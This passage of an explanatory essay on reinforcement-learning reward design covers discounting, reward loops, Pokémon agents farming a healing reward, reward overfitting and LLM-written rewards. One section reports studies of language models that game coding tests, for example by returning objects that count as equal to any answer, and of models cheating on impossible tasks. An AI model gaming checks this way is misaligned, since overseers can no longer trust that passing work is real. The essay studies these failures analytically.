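With γ at 0.9, reaching the goal becomes the best policy because most of the step penalties are too far in the future to count for much. But wandering forever also becomes better than dying, and is only about 2 points worse than reaching the goal.

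Even a valid reward can teach an agent to end the episode. If the goal earned 50, reaching it would return 30, far better than dying. But an untrained agent that takes 200 steps to reach the goal gets −150, so dying scores much better until it finds a shorter route. Researchers pass on a second-hand story about an agent that was learning to cross a room. Staying in the room brought frequent negative rewards, while leaving ended the episode without a penalty, so the agent learned to walk straight out.

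Positive rewards per step cause the opposite problem. Knox uses a grid in which the agent should reach a goal as fast as possible. If each move towards the goal earns 1 and other moves earn nothing, the agent does best by never arriving, because it can repeatedly step away without penalty and earn 1 for stepping back. A penalty of 1 for every move that doesn't approach the goal removes this incentive, but the designer then has to know the right move in every square, and the reward becomes wrong if the goal moves. A penalty of 1 per step until the agent arrives avoids both problems. The undiscounted return is then minus the time taken.

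A positive constant reward makes sense when the task is to keep going. *CycleRL* (2026), which trains a controller for an autonomous bicycle, gives a constant reward for every step the bicycle remains operational, and further rewards for matching the commanded speed and direction. In *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* (2024), the agent gets a reward between 0 and 1 at each step for staying close to a path and upright. Since no step can earn less than zero, the agent never gains by ending the episode early. The reward for staying upright is flawed, though, because a bicycle has to lean to follow a curve.

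With discounting, a constant reward for staying up ranks all policies the same way as Randløv's penalty for falling. If the bicycle falls after T steps, a reward of 1 per step returns (1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), while a penalty of 1 for the fall returns −γᵀ. Both rise with T, and the rankings match because either return can be turned into the other by multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant. Without discounting, the penalty is −1 whether the bicycle falls after 7 metres or 7 kilometres, so it no longer favours longer rides.

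### The discount factor as part of the reward

Knox shows how the discount factor can decide between two behaviours in an endless task with two loops, each two steps long. The left loop earns 1 on its first step and nothing on its second. The right loop earns nothing on its first step and 2 on its second. Their returns are

left = 1 / (1 − γ²)

right = 2γ / (1 − γ²)

The right loop always earns twice as much per lap as the left loop, but it is better only when the discount factor γ is above 0.5. When γ is below 0.5, the left loop is better.

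Large rewards can almost disappear in the same way. Discounting depends on how far a reward is from the agent's current decision, unlike the time factor in Dota 2, which follows the game clock. The table shows the effect on a reward of 1 that is 1,000 steps ahead.

| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Steps until a reward loses 90% of its value | Value of a reward of 1 after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
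| 0.9 | 10 steps | 22 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 229 | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 2,301 | 0.37 |

Discounting shrinks rewards gradually with distance, and a reward at the effective horizon still keeps about 37% of its value. But with γ at 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away would have to be about 23,000 to match a reward of 1 now. Rewards that far off give very little guidance on early decisions with late consequences, such as which Pokémon to start a game with.

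The length of a step matters too. Self-driving agents often act every tenth of a second, so with γ at 0.99 a reward loses 90% of its value in 23 seconds and 99.9% in 69 seconds. If an engineer doubles the number of decisions per second and leaves γ alone, these times halve. To keep them the same, the engineer must replace γ with its square root, about 0.995. The engineer must also halve any penalty per step, or the penalty per second will double.

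Knox separates the discount factor that defines the task, and so determines which policy is best, from the one the learning algorithm uses. The algorithm's discount factor can be set lower to make learning more stable, but the agent then pursues a slightly different objective. In the deep reinforcement learning papers Knox has seen, the algorithm's discount factor was never above 0.999 and usually no higher than 0.99. A designer who checks a reward without discounting and then trains at 0.99 may therefore get an agent that does well at a different task.

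For tasks that end, Knox recommends leaving discounting out of the task definition, because people don't discount outcomes exponentially when they judge them and undiscounted returns are easier to read. The algorithm can still discount during training. Klassen's example seems to me to support this advice, even though discounting protects against a loop there. Heading for the goal is optimal with a discount factor of 0.99 but not without discounting. The loop is an error in the reward, and the lower discount factor only hides it until someone raises the factor.

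Tasks that never end are harder, because without discounting their returns can be infinite. Knox also relays an argument that such a task may have no best policy among those a neural network can represent. If the network can't behave ideally everywhere, the best compromise may depend on where the agent starts. Favouring the usual starting points doesn't solve this, because an agent that runs forever may spend nearly all its time in states it reaches long after the start.

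### Checking loops, endings and horizon

A designer can check for loops by finding the quickest way for the agent to collect a reward and return to the same situation, then adding up the rewards and penalties along the way. To check the endings, the designer can compare the total reward for failing as fast as possible, never finishing, and succeeding as slowly as the designer would accept. The horizon check depends on the longest gap between a decision and the reward that should guide it.

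Jueng's grid game passes all of these checks with its original numbers. Any loop loses the agent at least 0.2, reaching the goal earns far more than wandering forever or falling into a pit, and the goal is well within the effective horizon.

Suppose the board grows to 50 squares by 50, with the nearest pit still four steps from the start. The goal is now 98 steps away, and the shortest route returns −1.92. Wandering still returns −2, so the reward remains valid, but the agent gains only 0.08 by reaching the goal instead of wandering.

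Raising γ to 0.99 increases that gain to about 7.5, but wandering now returns −10, the same as falling into the pit. At 0.999, the shortest route returns −0.2, the pit −10.3 and wandering −100, so an agent that hasn't found the goal gets a much higher return by jumping into the pit. To prevent this, the designer would have to raise the pit penalty from 10 to more than 100, or cut the step penalty from 0.1 to less than 0.01.

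## How wrong numbers show in the trained agent

Designers often discover a wrong number when the trained agent does something odd. Several errors can produce the same odd behaviour, so the most informative experiments change one reward at a time and retrain the agent. In *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025) did this with a 1996 Game Boy game. The player explores a map of towns, routes and caves, catches creatures called Pokémon, and uses them to fight wild Pokémon and other trainers. Pokémon lose health in battle and gain levels by winning.

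The task covered roughly the first fifth of the game. Its true task measure was the number of milestones reached, out of seven: entering Viridian Forest, beating a gym leader called Brock, entering the cave of Mt. Moon, arriving in Cerulean City, beating the gym leader there, Misty, finishing a quest for a character called Bill, and defeating a thief. The agent presses one button per step. An episode starts with a budget of 10,240 steps, and every completed event adds 2,048. The reward has four terms:

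| Term | Reward |
|---|---|
| Event (a trainer battle or a step in a quest) | 2 |
| Navigation | 0.005 for each map square not yet visited in the episode |
| Healing | 2.5 × the fraction of its full health that a Pokémon regains, added up over the party |
| Level | 0.5 per level until the party's levels add up to 22, then 0.125 |

Pleines and colleagues trained each variant five times with different random seeds. They tested the agents at 25 points during training, running 30 episodes each time, and recorded 30 playthroughs by skilled humans. The baseline agent starts with Squirtle, a water Pokémon with an advantage over Brock's rock Pokémon. It reached an average of 4.19 of the seven milestones, while the humans reached all of them.

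### Staying at home or never stopping

Without the navigation reward, the agent visited 35 squares and reached no milestones. With ten times the navigation reward, it explored almost constantly, beat Brock in only 4% of episodes and averaged 1.04 milestones. It avoided battles and menus because they used up steps it could use to find new squares.

Suppose an agent finds a new square every five steps. With a reward of 0.005 per new square, it earns 0.001 per step from exploring, so an event with a reward of 2 is worth up to 2,000 steps. With a reward of 0.05 per square, the limit drops to 200 steps. The baseline agent needed about 5,600 steps to beat Brock, with only a few other events on the way.

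The agent trained with the larger reward explored less, visiting 3,284 squares per episode compared with the baseline agent's 4,275. The baseline agent completed more events, so its episodes were much longer. *Results*, a report on a later project that trained an agent to play the whole game, calls optimising for exploration "super powerful, but hard to tune".

The event reward has a scale problem too. Getting an optional potion from another character earns 2, the same as beating a gym leader. The baseline agent reached Cerulean City in 85% of episodes but beat Misty in only 27%, often skipping her because the story continues without her. Pleines and colleagues suggest that critical events may need a stronger reward, though Misty is also a hard opponent.

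### Battles that never end

Agents that started with Bulbasaur, a grass Pokémon, entered the Mt. Moon cave in 94% of episodes but never reached Cerulean City on the other side. They had found a way to earn the healing reward by fighting the cave's wild bats, called Zubats. Bulbasaur and a Zubat can drain health from each other, so a battle between them lasts almost indefinitely. When Bulbasaur was about to faint, the agent took it to a Pokémon Center, which restores all health, and collected another reward. These agents healed about 399 times per episode, compared with 13 for the baseline agent.

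Healing is a means of winning battles, so rewarding it separately is a salience error. The reward also counts health gained but not health lost, so the agent earns 1 every time a Pokémon loses 40% of its health and regains it. A full heal from near fainting earns almost 2.5, more than beating a gym leader. Bhatti and colleagues' Doom reward subtracts for lost health, so the same cycle would earn nothing under it.

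The baseline runs alone would have given little sign of this problem, since agents with Squirtle usually avoided it. Tuning the numbers only with Squirtle would have led to reward overfitting, where a reward suits one setting and fails in others. In several other variants, the agent found a simpler version in at least one run in five, fighting wild Pokémon near its home town and going back to the player's mother for free healing.

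Removing the healing reward helped the agents that had exploited it. The share of episodes in which they reached Cerulean City rose from 0 to 26% with Bulbasaur, and from 53% to 88% with the fire Pokémon Charmander. With Squirtle, however, the average fell from 4.19 milestones to 3.94. A player whose Pokémon have all fainted restarts at the last Pokémon Center visited. The healing reward was the only term that encouraged these visits, so without it the agents almost never went to a Center and had to walk back from their home town each time.

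### One button press

When Pleines and colleagues let the agent choose its first Pokémon, it consistently took Charmander, although Squirtle is the best choice against Brock. Charmander was simply the closest. Reaching Squirtle takes one more button press, and reaching Bulbasaur takes two more.

Choosing a Pokémon completes an event worth 2. With γ at 0.997, delaying that reward by one step costs

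2 × (1 − 0.997) = 0.006

Beating Brock also earns 2, but takes more than 3,000 steps. At the moment of choosing, that reward is worth at most

2 × 0.997³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00024

Even if Squirtle turned a certain defeat into a certain victory, the reward gained would be only about a twenty-fifth of the reward lost to the extra press. The new Pokémon also arrives at level 5 and brings a level reward of 2.5, which raises the loss from the delay to 0.0135. The reward for beating Brock would have to be about 111 to offset that loss.

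With γ at 0.999, the delay would reduce the discounted reward by 0.0045, and the victory would be worth about 0.1. Squirtle would then be the better choice if it raised the chance of beating Brock by more than about five percentage points. Pleines and colleagues tried discount factors up to 0.9995 before settling on 0.997, so the higher values presumably made learning worse in other ways.

Choosing Charmander mainly slows the agent in this part of the game. Without the healing reward, agents with Charmander still beat Brock in 94% of episodes, compared with 99% for Squirtle, but took about 11,700 steps instead of 5,500. Charmander may be the better choice over the whole game because it can learn Cut, a move the player needs later. The later project, described in *The Environment*, starts every game with Bulbasaur or Charmander to guarantee a Pokémon that can learn it. The agent's choice was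 not based on speed or on Cut.

### Levels without a level reward

Removing the level reward gave the highest average of any variant, 4.60 milestones. The agent's strongest Pokémon reached the same level as before, about 27.5. Most events are trainer battles, which also bring experience, so the event reward already encouraged the agent to gain levels. Gaining a level also triggers the healing reward, so the agent had been rewarded for levels in three ways.

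The level reward led agents to catch more Pokémon. It counts the levels of the whole party, so catching a level-5 Pokémon early on earns 2.5, more than an event does. Agents carried about 3.5 Pokémon with this reward and 1.6 without it.

The improvement from 4.19 to 4.60 may be chance. The standard deviation between runs was 0.2 for the baseline and 0.7 without the level reward. With five runs each, the difference of 0.41 has a standard error of about 0.33. Pleines and colleagues also report each variant's best test point, which favours variants whose results fluctuate more. The results still suggest that the level reward was unnecessary. Removing the navigation reward or multiplying it by ten had effects far larger than the spread between runs.

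A large spread in results can be a symptom of wrong reward numbers. Agents that chose their own Pokémon beat Brock in 79% of episodes, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. Four runs that nearly always beat him and a fifth that never did would produce roughly those figures, and that pattern would fit one run getting stuck on healing near home. In that case, a designer who trained only once would have had a four-in-five chance of missing the problem.

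### Pacing and button-mashing

In *PokeRL*, Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026) worked on three much shorter tasks in the same game: leaving the house, reaching the tall grass outside town, and winning the first battle against a rival. Their early agents paced between two squares, pressed the A button over and over, or did nothing.

The reward explains the pacing. It includes 1 for moving to a new square, another 0.5 for visiting a position for the first time, 20 for reaching the grass, and 0.2 times the distance moved. An agent that walks back and forth for 100 steps therefore earns as much from distance as from reaching the grass.

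Mudireddy and Patibandla responded by penalising repeated visits, action patterns and presses of the same button. Large penalties made training collapse, so they settled on values between 0.02 and 0.2. The share of episodes with loops fell from 41.2% to 4.7%. But they defined a loop as more than ten visits to one position or more than twenty detections of a repeated pattern. This is close to what they penalised, so the drop mostly shows that the agent learned to avoid the penalties.

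The finished system completed the three tasks in about 65%, 60% and 50% of episodes. It is unclear how much the penalties helped without the same figures for an agent trained without them. Removing the distance reward would have been a more direct fix, since the agent already earned reward for new squares.

### Whether better learners do more damage

All of these agents played far worse than people. A more capable agent might make better use of the intended rewards, or it might find more ways to exploit the flawed ones. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this with nine flawed rewards in four simulations: highway traffic, pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid.

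"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" sorts the flaws into three kinds. Misweighting means rewarding the right things in the wrong proportions. An ontological error replaces the intended quantity with a different one, such as average speed instead of commuting time. A scope error measures the right quantity in too small an area, for example on highways but not on local streets.

Pan and colleagues mainly varied the size of the agent's neural network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000. For five of the nine rewards, larger networks performed worse on the true measure of the task, and in four of these cases performance dropped suddenly. One agent controlled a car joining a highway and earned reward for the average speed of all the cars. With a small network, the agent merged and slowed the other cars slightly, but with a larger one it stopped on the ramp and never joined.

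Stopping does score higher than merging under this reward. Suppose 20 cars are driving at 30 metres per second and slow to 27 to let one more in. The average speed of all 21 is then 27. If the extra car instead stops on the ramp and the others keep their speed, the average is 600/21, or about 28.6, even though the people in the stopped car never get home.

Only one of the four misweighted rewards did harm, while three of the four ontological errors and the single scope error did. These nine examples, which the researchers made up themselves, are too few to support a general rule. The flawed reward and the true task measure were positively correlated in most cases, including some in which larger networks did worse, so a positive correlation did not guarantee safety.

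Two of the five failures are debatable. In the pandemic simulation, the larger network kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low by acting early. It did worse only because the true task measure included the political harm of imposing restrictions before people could see the need. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin, which counted as a failure because the true task measure was the cost of treatment.

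Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reversed the insulin task, making health the true task measure and giving the cost of insulin priority in the training reward. They compared agents trained on flawed rewards with a reasonable existing policy for each task. The trained agents did much worse in all three of the tasks taken from Pan and colleagues:

| Task | Existing policy | Trained on the flawed reward | Trained on the true task measure |
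|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −930 |
| Pandemic | −12.3 | −29.6 | −2.7 |
| Insulin | −72,600 | −599,000 | −43,400 |

This confirms that such rewards can do serious damage, but Laidlaw and colleagues did not test whether the damage grows with network size.

More recent experiments with language models have produced conflicting results. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models to write programs and rewarded them when the programs passed an incomplete set of tests. A program could also pass by cheating, for instance by returning an object that counts as equal to any answer. By the end of training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters cheated in 8% of its solutions, one with 7 billion in 48% and one with 14 billion in 65%. The largest model's pass rate on the complete tests rose to 49% and then fell to 12%, while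 its pass rate on the incomplete tests reached 86%.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite trend. The researchers trained models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones, using a reward that checked only the form of the response and strongly favoured refusals. The share of responses that exploited the reward fell from 42.6% for the model with 2 billion parameters to 18.3% for the one with 32 billion. The largest model still did worse after this training than before it in 54.9% of comparisons.

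Part of the difference may be that one exploit is harder than the other. Refusing takes no skill, so even the smallest model could do it, but tricking the programming tests takes some knowledge of programming. That would explain why only Beigi and colleagues saw a threshold, but not why larger models exploited Yao and colleagues' reward less.

Model size and skill at maximising reward are also different things. In another of Yao and colleagues' experiments, one exact refusal phrase earned 5 points and every other response lost 1. GRPO raised the reward most slowly and did the least damage of the three training algorithms they compared on the smallest model.

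Other researchers have tested finished models, whose training rewards are mostly not public. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) used coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more, but newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in 120 attempts at impossible coding tasks, while three other models cheated a total of 264 times. So a capable model doesn't necessarily cheat, and differences in training probably explain much of the gap between models.

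In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build software against visible tests, then ran hidden tests that combined the same features. Nearly all the agents passed the visible tests, but stronger models did better on the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues call the gap between the two results reward hacking, although a weaker model may also fail the hidden tests because it writes worse software.

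Whether a model cheats also seems to depend on how hard the task is for that model. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) tested eight models on twenty tasks and found that cheating tended to cluster on tasks at the limit of what the models could solve. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) limited how many correct solutions could count in each training step. The lower the limit, the sooner the models went back to cheating.

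Greater ability therefore makes it easier for an agent both to find exploits and to succeed honestly. The second effect helps only if honest success earns more reward than the exploit. In the traffic example, the agent earns the most by stopping on the ramp, so a better learner will just stop there more reliably.

### A wrong reward or a failure to learn

Comparing total rewards can show whether bad behaviour comes from the reward function or from poor learning. *Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2022) gives the example of a helicopter that flies worse under a learned policy than with a human pilot. If the human's flight earns more reward than the policy's, the learning algorithm needs work; otherwise, the reward function does.

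The Pokémon results show that the comparison needs care. The table below applies Ng's test to the averages from Pleines and colleagues, counting only the event and navigation rewards. It leaves out 13 events because even the agent that never left home had that many, which suggests that they were complete at the start. The agents' step counts come from the step budget, and the humans' come from the average time they took to finish Cerulean City.

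| Reward function | Player | Events | Squares | Steps | Total reward | Reward per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Baseline agent | 38 | 4,275 | 88,800 | 98 | 1.1 |
| Original | Humans | 37 | 1,997 | 16,800 | 84 | 5.0 |
| Navigation × 10 | Agent trained on it | 3 | 3,284 | 16,400 | 170 | 10.4 |
| Navigation × 10 | Baseline agent | 38 | 4,275 | 88,800 | 291 | 3.3 |
| Navigation × 10 | Humans | 37 | 1,997 | 16,800 | 174 | 10.3 |

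The baseline agent's main problem was learning rather than the reward. Under the original reward, the agent earned a higher total than the humans, who reached every milestone, but it took about five times as many steps. The humans earned reward more than four times as fast, so a much better policy was available under the same reward.

With the navigation reward multiplied by ten, the totals mislead in the other direction, making it look as if the agent failed to learn. It earned only 170, while the baseline agent's behaviour would have earned 291, but most of that difference comes from the longer episodes that events make possible. The agent's effective horizon was 333 steps, so training gave it almost no incentive to gain extra steps at the end of an episode. Per 1,000 steps, it earned three times as much as the baseline agent and about as much as the humans. Healing and levels would put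 the humans somewhat ahead, but the reward is still a bad one because ignoring the game earns almost as much as playing it well.

These rates are averages over whole episodes, including long stretches when the baseline agent may have been stuck. It would be better to run both players for the same number of steps and compare their returns, computed with the discount factor used in training.

The reward also appears to have caused the endless battles. Agents with Bulbasaur that trained without the healing reward earned about 25 more from events and navigation than those that trained with it. Their roughly nine heals per episode would have added at most 75 under the full reward, bringing the difference to at most about 100. The agents in the cave could make up that difference if each of their 399 heals restored a tenth of Bulbasaur's health on average. They probably earned more than that from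 healing, because they also visited a Pokémon Center 88 times per episode, often with Bulbasaur close to fainting. Recording each reward term separately would show whether healing made up the difference.

Even when the test points to learning, the cause may lie outside the learning algorithm. In Bill's quest, the agent must take three actions in a fixed order without leaving his house. In a variant with faster text, 71% of agents visited the house, but only 19% finished the quest. With the same reward, agents with a memory of earlier steps finished it in 48% of episodes, which was almost every time they reached the city. Changing the reward also would not have stopped some of Mudireddy and Patibandla's agents from spinning in place. They spun because the first press of a direction button only turns the character, and the program had treated it as a full step.

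A language model may also have misbehaved before training started. To check for this, Yao and colleagues pick out the responses that earned more reward than the original model's response to the same question. If exploits are more common among these than among all responses, the training is probably creating new failures. They often found this pattern in their experiments.

The most direct check is to change the reward and see whether the behaviour changes. When Beigi and colleagues switched a cheating model to the complete tests, its cheating rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 training steps. After 80 steps they switched back to the incomplete tests, and frequent cheating returned within 22 steps, although it had first taken 164 steps to develop.

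## Revising the numbers by trial and error, by hand and by language model

Most designers revise the first numbers they write. They train an agent, watch what it does, change the reward and train again. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners, and 22 of them had refined their most recent reward function by trial and error. They add that the reward functions in all the driving papers Knox and colleagues surveyed were also refined this way.

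Most of the practitioners judged a reward by watching the trained agent (18 people) or by plotting some measure of performance during training (15). Only six plotted the return, and only two calculated the reward for example episodes. Comparing the rewards for a crashed car and a parked one is a check of this last kind, and it needs no training.

Thirteen practitioners had changed a reward because the agent stopped improving too early, and seven because it had found a loophole. Designers therefore adjust the same numbers both to help the agent learn and to correct a reward whose best policy is not the one they want.

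In an experiment in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (2025), participants went through this loop with a simulated robot arm, reviewing videos and learning curves before each change. One participant ended up with a weight of 1 on the penalty for the robot's actions, compared with 7.5 in the original reward, so watching the results evidently doesn't lead everyone to the same number.

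In Booth and colleagues' Hungry Thirsty sessions, participants tried an average of 4.1 reward functions. Before at least one of their changes, about half of them named an error they had noticed. Participants typically kept editing after they had written a valid reward function.

### Reward overfitting

A reward function is overfitted when a designer has tuned it so closely to one algorithm or setting that it does worse than an alternative across others. Booth and colleagues define this formally. Let M(r, D) be the average true task measure of agents trained with reward function r in a set of conditions D, where a condition is a combination of algorithm, settings and environment. Then r₁ is overfitted to the conditions D₁ if there is some other reward function r₂ for which

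M(r₁, D₁) > M(r₂, D₁)

M(r₁, D) < M(r₂, D)

where D is the wider range of conditions.

To see how common this is, Booth and colleagues trained agents on Hungry Thirsty with 5,196 reward functions. Each consisted of four numbers between −1 and 1, and they had already removed some that obviously favoured drinking forever. The agents used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the return from each action in each state. For each reward function, they trained ten agents and counted the steps on which the agents were not hungry over all 2,000 training episodes. They then changed one setting and ranked the reward functions again.

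Kendall's τ measures how well two such rankings agree. It is 1 when they are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Between rankings made with discount factors of 0.99, 0.8 and 0.5, τ ranged from 0.04 to 0.12. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.12 means that two reward functions picked at random are in the same order in both rankings 56% of the time, only slightly more than the 50% expected by chance. Changing the learning rate, which controls how far each experience moves the estimates, gave a τ of 0.11.

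One of the largest differences came from the reward function [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], which lists the rewards for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. In a repeat with 1,000 agents, the agents were fed for about 47 steps per episode with γ at 0.8 but only about 6 with γ at 0.99.

Slow learning is a likelier explanation for the problem than the goal these numbers describe, which is probably sound. Every episode lasts 200 steps, so adding 1 to each number doesn't change which policy is best, and the result, [0, 0, 0, 1.1], is close to the true task measure. An agent that stays hungry forever has a return of −1/(1 − γ), which is −5 when γ is 0.8 and −100 when γ is 0.99. If the agent's estimates start near zero, they must fall twenty times as far at the higher discount factor, and until they do, actions it has seldom tried look better than they are.

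Booth and colleagues also compared four algorithms: Q-learning and three that use neural networks (A2C, DDQN and PPO). This time they used 107 reward functions that participants had written during the sessions and were valid in the easy layouts. For five of the six pairs of algorithms, τ was between −0.08 and 0.13. Only PPO and A2C agreed somewhat, with a τ of 0.25. The best reward function for both was the true task measure, [0, 0, 1, 1].

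Some of this disagreement is noise. Booth and colleagues singled out [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] because it scored 232,055 with DDQN and only 107 with A2C, averaged over ten agents. When they trained 30 more agents with each algorithm, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, so the gap was still large but had almost halved. Random variation alone lowers τ, so reward functions are probably more transferable than the correlations suggest.

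The reward function [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], the best of the 5,196 with γ at 0.99, did transfer fairly well. In the larger repeats, it also beat the original winner with γ at 0.8 and roughly matched the winner at 0.5, but it fell well behind the best alternative at a higher learning rate. Its four numbers are the true task measure multiplied by 0.55, with 0.05 then subtracted from each. A designer who tuned only the scale and the constant would have found them without risking a change in the best policy.

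### Rewards that participants passed over

To check whether participants had overfit their reward functions, Booth and colleagues retrained agents with every reward function each person had tried. Twenty-two people had tried more than one and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts. Fifteen of them (68%) had tried a reward function that did much better than the one they submitted when used with at least one of the three neural-network algorithms.

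"Much better" meant at least 20,000 more steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes, or an average of four per episode. The test also did not account for the algorithm and settings each participant had chosen, so someone who correctly rejected a reward because it failed with PPO would count as overfitting if that reward did well with DDQN. The result shows that hand-tuned rewards often transfer badly, but it does not establish that 15 people chose badly. When performance is averaged over the three algorithms, the share counted as overfitting drops to 11 of 24, or 46%.

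In the clearest example, participant P20 tried the reward numbers [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which scored 138,092 with DDQN, but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which scored 1,031. These scores correspond to about 28 and 0.2 steps without hunger per episode, respectively.

The two reward functions differ mainly in scale. Dividing the second by 100 gives [−0.05, 0.15, 0.05, 1], so the ratios changed only a little. In the trip used earlier to test P25's numbers, going to the food earns more than staying at the water under both functions, with 9.0 against 2.9 under the first and 1,010 against 435 under the second. P20's final numbers still described roughly the right task, but they probably failed with DDQN because they were too large for the network to learn from.

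Overfitting also distorts research. Suppose a team tunes a reward while developing a new algorithm, then removes one component of the algorithm to test whether it matters. If performance drops, the component may be useful, or the reward may suit only the version the team tuned it for. Such a comparison can easily flip. For Jaeger and colleagues' driving agents, which of two rewards did better depended on the batch size.

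### Why the best training reward can differ from the goal

So far, a reward that suits only one learner has looked like a defect. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treat it as something to aim for. They separate the reward an agent learns from and the fitness by which somebody judges its life, which here is the same thing as the true task measure. The optimal reward function for a given agent is the one that leads to the highest average fitness:

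r* = arg maxᵣ E[F(h)]

where h is everything that happens while the agent learns with reward r, F(h) is its fitness, and the average covers all the environments it might face. Nothing in this definition requires r* to resemble F.

Singh and colleagues invented Hungry Thirsty to test the idea. They searched 3,240 reward functions, giving each agent 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid. The best was [−0.05, −0.01, 1.0, 0.5], which penalises thirst while the agent is hungry, even though drinking contributes nothing directly to fitness. It and many others beat every reward function based on fitness alone.

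Rewarding the agent for not being hungry and giving it zero otherwise did very poorly. Singh and colleagues suggest this was because the agent never received a negative reward. Its initial estimates were close to zero, so small penalties would have made the actions it had tried look worse than untried ones and pushed it to explore. This would also explain why subtracting 0.05 from each number helped in Booth and colleagues' experiment.

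The thirst penalty helped only when it was small. The best difference in reward between being only hungry and being both hungry and thirsty was 0.04, and only a fairly narrow range of values beat the best reward function without the penalty. When the difference was too large, the agents drank and did not eat enough. In P25's reward function it was 1.3, more than thirty times the best value. Under the best reward function, a successful trip to the food in the hardest small layout is worth 4.95 and staying at the water is worth −0.29, so even with the shaping, the right behaviour is worth much more.

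Another experiment used a reward even less closely tied to fitness. Agents could eat only by opening a closed box and taking the food on the next step, and in one version there was no food for the first 10,000 of their 20,000 steps. The best of more than 54,000 reward functions gave a smaller penalty for hunger when a box was half open. Agents trained with it learned to open boxes before there was any food, so they could eat as soon as it appeared, whereas agents with a purely fitness-based reward had to start learning then.

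Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, explain that a reward other than the true task measure can help because it can offset some of the limits on computation, memory and data that every practical agent has. An agent with no such limits would find the best policy under the true task measure directly, so no other reward could improve its performance.

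### When tuning becomes a mistake

Singh and colleagues' argument justifies tuning a reward to a particular learner, but only if the designer judges the results by the true task measure. Their search scored thousands of reward functions by that measure. A person who tries four, watches a few episodes of each and keeps the one that looks best is using a much less reliable method.

Luck alone can mislead someone who revises reward numbers by trial and error. If five equally good reward functions get one training run each, and results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best run will on average score nearly 12 points above its reward function's true average. Training several agents with the chosen reward before accepting it removes most of this overestimate, but takes more computing time.

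Tuning also goes wrong when the designer tests too few situations. A designer who tested P23's reward only on the easy Hungry Thirsty layouts, or the Pokémon healing reward only with Squirtle, would have seen little reason to change it.

Finally, a tuned reward that does no harm in training can still mislead when it is used to compare results. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the task and once as a setting of the learning algorithm. The designer can then change the training version to suit the algorithm and compare results using the other, which stays fixed. A designer who keeps only one version loses track of which numbers express a goal and which help the agent learn, as happened in the driving papers with unlabelled shaping.

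### Eureka and automated revision

A language model that can write code can also run this loop, and far more often than a person would. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a description of a robot task and the simulator's source code without the reward. GPT-4 wrote 16 reward functions. The system trained a policy with each one and scored the policy on the benchmark's own task measure, such as the share of successful attempts.

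The system then kept the best reward function and showed GPT-4 how the value of each term in it had changed during training. Ma, Liang and colleagues call this summary reward reflection. If a term had hardly changed, for example, GPT-4 could rescale, rewrite or remove it. GPT-4 wrote 16 versions in each of five rounds. With five separate runs per task, Eureka could try 400 reward functions, about a hundred times as many as a participant tried in the Hungry Thirsty sessions.

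The comparison covered 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot, including walking machines and hands that pass objects to each other. The human-written rewards came from the researchers who designed the tasks. Ma, Liang and colleagues report that Eureka outperformed these rewards on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% (24 tasks) seems to include ties, because in the detailed results Eureka matched or beat the human rewards on all nine tasks in one group and 15 of 20 in the other.

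The benchmark's designers had tuned the learning algorithm to work well with the human rewards, which gave those rewards an advantage in the test. Eureka had an advantage too, because it chose among hundreds of candidates using the same measure that decided the final comparison. GPT-4's first attempts were worse on average than the human rewards. The result is therefore better evidence for the value of a large search than for GPT-4 having better intuitions than the researchers.

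Revising the reward functions helped more than generating more of them, as two rounds of 16 beat a single round of 32. Removing the statistics on individual reward terms lowered the average score by 28.6% on the nine tasks where the researchers tested this.

In another experiment, Eureka started from the human reward instead of from scratch. On the tasks tested, this did better than either the human reward or Eureka alone, even when the human reward was poor. Ma, Liang and colleagues take this as a hint that designers usually know which variables matter but are worse at turning them into a reward. That would make salience errors less common than scale errors, at least for robots, where the relevant variables are mostly quantities such as distance and speed. This hypothesis fits the results, but the experiment did not test it.

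Eureka also needs a task measure before it can start, and a good score on that measure may not be what people want. The researchers trained a simulated humanoid to run, replacing the automatic summary with a person's written comments. It ran a little more slowly than the version Eureka had optimised for the benchmark, but its gait was safer and more stable, as the person had asked, and a large majority of 20 people who compared videos preferred it.

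Later work found that results vary widely between searches. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) compared Eureka with a newer method over ten runs each and concluded that a designer needs many runs to find a high-performing reward. Eureka failed almost completely on a task with a robot arm and a cabinet, and neither method consistently beat the original reward on the humanoid task.

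### Designing a racing reward without a score

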